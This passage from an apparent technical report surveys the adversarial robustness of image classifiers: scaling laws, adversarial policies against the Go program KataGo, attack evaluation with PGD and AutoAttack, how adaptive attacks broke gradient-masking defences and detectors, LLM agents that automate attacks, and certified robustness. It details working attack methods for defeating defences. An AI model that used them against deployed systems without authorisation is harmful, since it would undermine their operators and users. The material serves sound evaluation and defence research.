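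Robust learning may also need more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for an idealised problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. According to Salvatore and colleagues' summary, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of input values. For an image with 3,072 input values, the square root is about 55, which gives some idea of the scale, although the proof does not give a figure for photographs. The success of synthetic training images supports this explanation. But Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples, 10,000 times as many as in the original training set, and its robust accuracy reached only 73.71%. Either synthetic images are a poor substitute for real ones, or a shortage of data is only part of the problem.

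The last explanation is that accuracy and robustness conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict can be inherent in the task and not a result of poor training. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model has to decide whether an input belongs to class +1 or class −1, and has two sources of information:

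- one strong feature, equal to the correct class 90% of the time and to the opposite class otherwise
- 1,000 faint features, each equal to 0.1 times the correct class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1

Any one faint feature is nearly useless, but the noise largely cancels out in their average, which has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A model that uses the average is therefore much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 barely affects the strong feature, so the model that uses it still scores 90%. But the same attacker can turn the average from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the model that uses the average wrong 99.9% of the time. No training method can avoid this choice between accuracy and robustness, because the faint features of an attacked +1 example look exactly like those of an untouched −1 example.

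It is less clear that this applies to photographs. People recognise photographs accurately and are not fooled by most of the changes that fool networks, so there must be features that are both informative and hard to disturb. The size of the trade-off also varies a good deal. Bunzel found two robust models that outperformed ordinary models of the same or similar design, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. One comparison used a related design, and the other used an ordinary model trained with an older recipe, so neither proves that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy. The average gaps in his tables show how much accuracy developers have given up so far, which may be more than necessary.

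These explanations can be true together. The invented example relies on many small effects adding up, and its faint features are the predictive but fragile kind that Ilyas and colleagues described. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Developers should collect or generate more data if data is the bottleneck, but if the task contains an unavoidable trade-off, more data will only help them measure more precisely what they have to give up.

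### Whether scale will solve the problem

Larger models and more data have improved many other abilities of machine-learning systems in a predictable way. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the same holds for robustness. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. With the best possible training images, it takes this form:

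loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from training runs. Making the network larger shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the second. Neither affects E, the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become.

The formula indicated that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computing used to train it, and a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, beat it by about one point. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is about a billion times the computing used for their best model, so the forecast extends far beyond the data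 and could be badly wrong in either direction. The formula also covers only one dataset and one family of networks.

Part of the ceiling comes from the test, which includes attacked images that no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 such images, and excluding them raises their best model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three members of the research team and one AI model picked out these images, so the exact number is uncertain. Even without these images, the model fails on about a fifth of the rest, and people do much better.

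*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of dataset sizes, comparing 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an average fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in weights with a fall of 13.4 points. If the trend for data alone held, the attack success rate would reach zero only at about 4 × 10¹⁷ images, some 17 million times the largest dataset in the comparison. Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many images.

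These results probably overstate the models' robustness, because the attacks were fixed disturbances, such as coloured shapes drawn over the picture, blur and changes of artistic style. The study did not search for the worst change to each image, so it tested resistance to unusual conditions more than resistance to a determined attacker. It also gives reason for caution about adversarial training, because the networks that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on images covered with geometric masks coped with masks of new shapes but not with masks in new colours.

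Developers can also use more computing power when the model runs, by letting it reason at length before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI in which longer reasoning helped language models resist many attacks in text but helped much less with images. A set of 200 photographs, altered to fool other models, fooled one of OpenAI's reasoning models 46% of the time, and 39% of the time when the model reasoned for as long as the experiment allowed.

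McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning cannot help a model that has already misread the picture. They compared three versions of a small model that answers questions about images, and asked each to identify the same 200 photographs with and without written reasoning:

| Adversarial training | Accuracy on altered images, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
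| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning gave a statistically significant improvement only in the two models with adversarial training. Large size did not make up for the lack of that training. On a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible answers, a model with 90 billion weights and no adversarial training scored 27.0% without reasoning and 27.5% with it.

A separate experiment used a stronger attack, with access to the model's weights and a very large perturbation budget of 64/255. The researchers reminded each model up to five times to trust a written description over the image. The reminders increased the number of steps the attack needed from about 6 to about 7 for the model without adversarial training, and from about 25 to about 63 for the model with the most. Extra computing at the time of use therefore seems to multiply the protection a model already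 has, but it mostly delayed this attacker, who could run more steps.

The pattern is similar for language models. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models are not consistently more robust unless their developers train them for safety. For every model in the study, attackers also gained more from extra computing than defenders did from extra adversarial training. Under these trends, large, adversarially trained models could still gain the advantage over attackers eventually.

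### The superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether adversarial examples exist only because classifiers are not yet good enough at their task. The best Go programs play far better than any human. Go also avoids the problem of altered images that no longer fit their labels, since the rules determine who has won.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. It won by inducing serious blunders, most famously by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. The same attack worked on other leading programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's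 help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against newly trained attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the earlier ring attack.

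Choosing a whole sequence of moves in Go is very different from changing pixels by up to 8/255, so the Go results are not evidence about robust accuracy on photographs. They do refute the general claim that a sufficiently capable system will be robust. KataGo became skilled by playing opponents like itself, and that skill did not predict how it would behave in positions such opponents never produce.

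### What has been proved impossible

Some limits on robustness can be proved. If two images have different correct labels and no pixel value differs between them by more than 16/255, the image halfway between them lies within 8/255 of both. A classifier can give that halfway image only one label, so it cannot be robust to changes of up to 8/255 on both originals, and no training method can reach 100% robust accuracy on data that contains such pairs.

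Other proofs use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose every input is a list of 3,072 independent random numbers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Two such inputs are typically about 78 units apart. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs, a theorem of geometry guarantees that at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 units of an error, whatever the classifier's design. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises the distance to 4.75. Under this assumption, any classifier that makes mistakes is easy to attack. Salvatore and colleagues cite a substantial body of work that treats adversarial examples as inevitable for reasons like this.

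However, the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because by the measurements described earlier, photographs of one class vary in perhaps 10 or 20 directions instead of thousands. The proofs about data needs and about the conflict with accuracy have the same limitation. They show that robustness is impossible, or requires more data or lower accuracy, when the data have certain properties, and nobody has shown that real images have those properties to the degree required.

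The predicted ceiling of 90% also does not prove that perfect robustness is impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues write that it is, but they infer this from a curve fitted to existing methods, and they call for new training algorithms and network designs. Perfect robustness is certainly possible if accuracy doesn't matter, since a classifier that calls every picture a cat never changes its answer, and it is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Researchers can also prove that a model's answer is stable around particular images, though the methods for doing so reduce accuracy further.

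A developer who claimed a robust accuracy of 85% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would therefore not contradict any theorem. But the claim would be almost ten points above the best model in the catalogue, so before crediting the defence, an auditor would have good reason to suspect that the attack used to test it was weak.

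## What testing by attack shows about a classifier

The result of an attack test depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong without an attack, and an attack makes it get 300 more wrong. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. The true figure cannot be higher, because the tester has already found 400 images that the classifier gets wrong. It can be lower, because the attack may have missed harmful changes to some of the other 600. If a better attack fools the classifier on 50 of those, robust accuracy is at most 55%, and no later attack can raise that limit.

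### Projected gradient descent

The most popular attack for such tests is projected gradient descent, the search that developers also run during adversarial training. In a test the weights stay fixed, and the search usually runs for longer. Each step follows this formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, L is the loss and α is the step size. "Proj" is the correction that keeps the image within the perturbation budget. For example, if a red value may rise no higher than 128 and a step takes it to 130, Proj returns it to 128.

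The search climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest one, so testers repeat it from random starting points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports similar results from different starting points and conjectures that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, although isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for that paper's own CIFAR-10 model. Croce and Hein (2020) retested the model with a stronger set of attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and its robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

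On other models, projected gradient descent can fail badly. Croce and Hein trace part of the problem to the fixed step size. The loss tends to level off after a few steps, so running 1,000 steps does not guarantee a strong attack. The usual loss function can also stall the attack, because its gradient shrinks as the classifier's confidence in the correct class, p, approaches 1. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p. If the scores for the two classes differ by 5, then 1 − p is about 0.0067. Multiplying both scores by 10 leaves every label the same, but the scores then differ by 50 and 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻²². A computer working at ordinary precision rounds p to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. The attack then stops, even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

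Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack with the usual loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.16%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. They fixed all the settings in advance, so that nobody has to tune it for each model:

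- Auto-PGD with the usual loss is a form of projected gradient descent that starts with large steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with the rescaled loss runs the same search, but tries to push the image into each of up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
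- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, watches the classifier's scores, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models whose answers involved no randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight.

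The table shows the reason for using four attacks. It gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack. One model comes from the original work on adversarial training, and the other three use defences that Pang, Chan and Xiao each proposed with colleagues in 2020.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, rescaled loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published figure |
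|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

If a tester had run only the first attack on Pang's model, they would have reported a robust accuracy of 89.48%, though other attacks fooled the model on every image. FAB did not fool Xiao's model on any extra images. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, fooled it on more images than the three attacks that do.

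An attack result is much more informative when someone has also proved a lower bound on accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one classifier of handwritten digits to 93.96% at a budget of 0.3, and the model's developers had proved that its accuracy under any attack within that budget was at least 93.32%. The true figure therefore lies between these two, a range of 0.64 points. Such narrow ranges are rare because the available proofs are too weak for most models.

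RobustBench applies AutoAttack to all the models on its leaderboard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard also gives the best known accuracy for each model, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure when another attack has fooled the model more often. An auditor should quote the lower figure. Even that figure, including the 75.28% for the best CIFAR-10 model, is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack.

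### How a defence can hide the gradient

A defence can stop gradient-based attacks without removing the errors those attacks are meant to find. Suppose a program rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classification. A tiny change to a value of 120 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent does not move from its starting point. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still raise the value to 126, which the program rounds to 130. The classifier then receives a different image and may well give it a different label.

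Researchers call this gradient masking. A tester who knows about the rounding can run the full defence to get the label, but calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually accurate enough to follow. This is an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against a particular defence. The tester may use everything the threat model allows an attacker to know.

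### Broken defences from 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, three studies used adaptive attacks to retest defences that had looked strong in their developers' own tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) retested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, drawn from seven papers. A detector only has to recognise that someone has altered an image, which had seemed easier than classifying the altered image correctly.

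Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets. In one design, a second neural network caught 98% of altered digits. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector as a single function. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

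Another detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first adaptive attack, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the defence partly worked. Carlini and Wagner worked out why the attack's search had stalled, chose a different loss, and fooled the defence 98% of the time. They still considered it the best of the ten, because on CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them.

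The failures had weak testing in common. Many developers had used quick attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, and what they took to be signs of any adversarial image turned out to be specific to those attacks. Results on handwritten digits also did not hold for photographs. One detector measured how typical an image was of its class, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it rated the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

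In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers at the ICLR 2018 conference that argued for robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. The researchers got past six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to each paper's own threat model.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone achieved. The developers' own results already showed that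 80% was too high, because images designed to fool a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access could use those images too.

Randomness also disrupts the gradient. One defence randomly resized each image and added a random border, and its developers thought that an attack covering many random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of these choices to find a usable direction for the attack, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defence, PixelDefend, used an image generator to clean each picture before classification. The generator's calculation was so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing when calculated back through it. An attack that left the generator out of the gradient calculation reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

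The two methods that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not refute their claims.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018, and to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences. Most gave no more protection than a baseline model.

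This time the attacks in the original papers were described as adaptive, but many were poorly adapted to the defences they tested. Some developers had reused an attack that had broken an older defence, without asking how to change it for the new one. Some had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to a wrong label, so even maximising it perfectly might not have caused a misclassification. Others had added adversarial training to their defence but trained against a weak attack, which left the model less robust than adversarial training alone would have. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers, though no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

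These studies refute particular claims and show that peer review did not catch the errors, but they do not provide a general failure rate. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, which they had chosen to illustrate different ideas rather than at random. They also point out that some of the underlying ideas may have merit. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences, and names adversarial training as a method that has withstood them, within the limits of its threat model.

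### Checks on a test report

An auditor can check a developer's test report for the mistakes behind these failures. Carlini and colleagues compiled a long checklist for researchers, and the table adapts the items that an auditor can most easily apply.

| Check | What the report should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited budget | Accuracy at larger and larger budgets | Accuracy never falls to the level of guessing |
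| Convergence | Results with twice as many attack steps | The longer attack fools the classifier on more images |
| Transferred attack | Results for images designed to fool similar models | These images succeed where the direct attack fails |
| Random noise | At least 10,000 random changes per image, within the budget | Noise finds errors that the attack missed |
| Number of steps | A comparison of one-step and many-step attacks | The one-step attack does better |
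| Working attack | Results of any new attack on a defence that others have already broken | The attack fails there too |
| Worst case per image | The share of images that survived every attack | The report gives only a separate score for each attack |

The check with an unlimited budget works because some results are impossible. An attacker who may change every colour value by half of the full range can turn any picture into the same plain grey square. The classifier can give that square only one label, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If a report gives 35% at that budget, the attack is not working properly, and its results at 8/255 are suspect too.

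Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but that some defences have required a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a developer should not present a low step limit as part of the threat model.

Separate scores for each attack can also be misleading. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, with 250 of them in common. Measured against either attack alone, the classifier has a robust accuracy of 60%. Together the attacks fool it on 550 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 45%.

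A test that passes all of these checks may still be unsound, so the checks are more useful for finding bad tests than for confirming good ones. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item. Athalye and colleagues had described five typical signs of masking, most of which appear in the table, and researchers began to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs miss some cases, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

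An auditor who finds a warning sign will want to run a better attack, which requires working code and the trained weights. Carlini and colleagues mention that in the 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

### When no attack succeeds

A developer whose model has survived many attacks may reason as follows:

1. If a harmful change to one of these images existed within the budget, the attacks would have found it.
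2. The attacks found no harmful change.
3. Therefore no harmful change to these images exists within the budget.

An honest record of the test can establish that the attacks found nothing. This shows that the classifier is robust only if the attacks would have found any harmful change, and that assumption is the weak point. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images. An attack with 1,000 steps tries 1,000 of them. Following the gradient works far better than random sampling, but only if the gradient points towards harmful changes. Tests of the defences that were later broken missed such changes because the gradient was unhelpful or the loss was poorly chosen. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no method of attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

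Attack tests are fairly reliable for ordinary classifiers with adversarial training. Attacks can use these models' gradients, researchers have attacked them for years, and standard test suites now make the results comparable. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the published robust accuracies of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were at most 4.58 percentage points too high. An auditor can reasonably treat such a model's AutoAttack score as close to its true robust accuracy on the tested images, though the score is not a guarantee.

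The reply does not extend to defences with an unusual design. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that does not by itself adapt to the defence, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. For defences that use randomness, they had to modify it by averaging 20 gradients at each step and leaving out FAB. The modified version lowered the published figures by more than 10 points in seven of nine cases, but modifying it required understanding how the defences worked. A developer can also keep adjusting a defence until it passes a well-known suite such as AutoAttack, and the defence may then resist little beyond those four attacks.

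Newer defences have also appeared robust until they were attacked properly. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work on "diffusion purification", which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change as well. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the apparent robustness collapsed once they calculated the gradient through the generator correctly and sampled its randomness properly. A fixed suite of attacks can also overestimate the robustness of some conventional models. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues, which corrects for one part of the loss drowning out another, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

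### Automating the search for weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs tuning to its defence. Later projects have automated parts of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* replaced the manual choice of attacks in AutoAttack with a program that assembles a combination from similar components. The program can produce a stronger suite, but it still chooses from attacks people have already invented.

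Talluri's AUTO-ART is a software framework with more than 50 attacks. It first screens a model for signs of masking and estimates its robustness from how well the network's internal features separate the classes. This estimate is about 30 times faster than running an attack. Talluri reports that the screen was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but this figure does not measure how many masked models it missed, which is the more dangerous error for an auditor. The quick estimates ranked models much as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. If there are no ties, this means the two methods agreed on which of two models was more robust about 90% of the time. But this agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate where AutoAttack is wrong, and the estimate has been validated only on one family of image networks. The work is a preprint by a single researcher,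 so the figures need independent confirmation.

Language models could automate reading a defence's code and inventing an attack for it, which Tramèr and colleagues thought required a person. Talluri summarises a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and others that tested this. The best agent broke 75% of defences written in the style of hacking exercises, but only 13% of real implementations. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%. Talluri attributes the gap to the complications of real code, such as dependence on particular versions of software libraries. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these rates are probably out of date.

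An auditor can already use such agents to find a classifier's failures, because anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered images through the classifier. A failed attack is weak evidence that a new defence works, because an agent that breaks only 21% of real defences will usually fail. To give a failed attack more weight, the auditor would need to know how often the same agent succeeds against similar defences that people have already broken.

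## What a mathematical certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output does not change anywhere within a stated region around one input. If a photograph has a certificate for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, no attack within that limit can change the label the model gives it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing a classifier with known attacks cannot give this guarantee, because a better attack might succeed even if they all fail.

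A mathematical certificate is different from certification, which is an official statement that a product conforms to a standard or a law. The two are easy to confuse because researchers call a classifier "certified" when a program has computed certificates for some of its inputs, even though no official body has examined it. An authority may accept robustness certificates as evidence for certification, but it also has to consider everything they leave out.

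Researchers summarise certificates as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee covering the whole perturbation budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks supply an upper bound. If a program proves 600 of 1,000 images safe and attacks succeed on 250 others, robust accuracy lies between 60% and 75%, because it is unknown whether the classifier is robust on the remaining 150.

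### Bounding the output layer by layer

The most direct way to get a certificate is to calculate how far an attacker could move each neuron's value within the budget. Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest value the attacker can give each pixel, uses them to bound the value of every neuron in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, no attack within the budget can change the label.

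A small invented network shows why the interval method often fails. One pixel can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Two neurons each copy it, and the output neuron subtracts one copy from the other and adds 0.1. A positive score means "cat". The copies always cancel, so the score is always 0.1. But the interval method keeps only the range of each copy, so it calculates that the difference could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2 and the score anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Because that range includes negative scores, the method gives no certificate, even though the label never changes.

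A tighter method describes each neuron's output with a formula in the pixel values instead of only a range. Both copies are then written as x, so their difference is exactly zero. Real networks also contain neurons that pass on positive numbers but replace negative ones with zero. If such a neuron's input could have either sign, no single straight line describes its output, so the method encloses the output between two lines. The computed range is then somewhat wider than the true one, and the gap grows from layer to layer.

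Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If the pixel's range in the example is cut into four pieces, each 0.05 wide, the interval method puts the score between 0.05 and 0.15 in every piece, which proves the label. In larger networks, programs usually split on neurons, treating "input positive" and "input negative" as separate cases. They continue until they have proved every case or found a counterexample, an allowed change that flips the label. Given unlimited time, this would settle every question. But the number of cases can double with each neuron, so 300 neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Programs use the bounds to prove large groups of cases at once, but they still often run out of time.

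### Limiting how fast the score can change

Developers can also build a network whose score cannot change quickly. If moving the input by a distance of 1 never changes the score by more than K, then K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. Take a two-class model that chooses its label by the sign of the score f(x). To flip the label, an attacker has to bring the score to zero, which requires a change of at least |f(x)| ÷ K to the input:

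certified radius = |f(x)| ÷ K

With a score of 0.6 and a K of 2, the radius is 0.3. For a model with more classes, the developer repeats the calculation for each rival class and takes the smallest radius.

It is hard to find a K that is not far too large. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid limit, but it may be too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no change to the input is doubled by every layer. If the true figure were 4, the certified radius would be 256 times too small.

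In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) deal with this by using only operations that never increase distances. Their network rotates lists of numbers with orthogonal matrices, shifts parts of the image sideways, and takes the absolute value of some entries. Each operation has a constant of 1, so the product is also 1, and because most of the operations preserve distances exactly, the limit stays close to the true value. They trained such networks with up to two billion weights. To save time, they used an approximation that let the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality during training, and corrected them after each pass through the data. The guarantee depends on the final matrices, which an auditor with access to the weights can check.

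### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no special architecture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier that copes well with random noise into one with certificates:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add fresh random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
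2. Run the original classifier on all the copies and return the most common label.
3. Use the vote counts to calculate a lower bound, p_A, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and an upper bound, p_B, on the probability of any other label.
4. Convert these bounds into a radius:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.9. All the other labels together have a probability of at most 0.1, so p_B can be set to 0.1:

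R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The method works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot shift much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the labels and the attacker moves the image straight toward it. In the example, the winning label keeps at least 75% of the vote after a change of length 0.3, and its share could fall to 50% only if the length reached 0.64.

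Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee depends on a sample. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", the true probability is at least about 0.9, with 99.9% confidence. A tester who certified 10,000 images at this confidence level could expect up to ten faulty certificates. Using more copies increases the radius only slowly. With σ at 0.5, the radius cannot exceed 1.60 even if all 10,000 copies agree, and using 100,000 copies raises that limit to 1.91.

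The guarantee applies to the voting procedure. If a company obtained certificates this way and then shipped the original classifier without the voting, to save thousands of runs per image, its product would have no guarantee.

The radius is also a Euclidean distance. A max-norm budget of 8/255 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, so a certificate for 0.64 does not cover it. That certificate covers max-norm budgets up to 0.64 ÷ √3,072, or just under 3/255. Certifying 1.74 with the same noise would require about 99.97% of the noisy copies to get the same label. Doubling σ to 1 would lower this requirement to about 96%, but noise that strong hides most of a small picture. Cohen and colleagues proved that no formula using the vote probabilities alone can justify a larger radius.

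| Method | Guarantee | If there is no certificate | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval and linear bounds | Certain | The label may still be stable | Mostly small networks trained for the purpose |
| Bounds with full case-splitting | Certain | The program found a counterexample or ran out of time | Small networks, or larger ones with few inputs |
| Lipschitz limits | Certain | The label may still be stable | Networks designed for the purpose |
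| Randomized smoothing | Holds with high probability | The label may still be stable | Almost any classifier that tolerates noise |

"Certain" here assumes that the software is correct. The word "exact" can also mislead, because Cohen and colleagues use it for methods that settle every case, while other researchers use it for any method that does not depend on sampling, including interval bounds that often fail to reach an answer.

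### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy that models keep under known attacks. The table gives recent results for networks with deterministic guarantees. The max-norm figures come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest between verification programs. The Euclidean figures come from Hu and colleagues. Tiny-ImageNet consists of 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

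| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max-norm 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Max-norm 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Max-norm 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

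The second row shows most clearly how much accuracy a developer loses by requiring proofs. RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy under known attacks at this budget. With proofs, the guaranteed accuracy is 35.49%, and clean accuracy also falls by about 36 points.

In exchange, the developer knows the robust accuracy on these test images almost exactly. The verification program had 1,000 seconds for each image and ran out of time on only 1.34% of them, so robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The range can be much larger for other networks, so a lower certified accuracy may mean only that a network is harder to analyse. For example, a wider version of the network in the first row has a higher clean accuracy (85.37%) but a lower certified accuracy (60.28%). The program failed to finish on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network, so the wider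 network's robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, while the narrower one's cannot exceed 72.62%.

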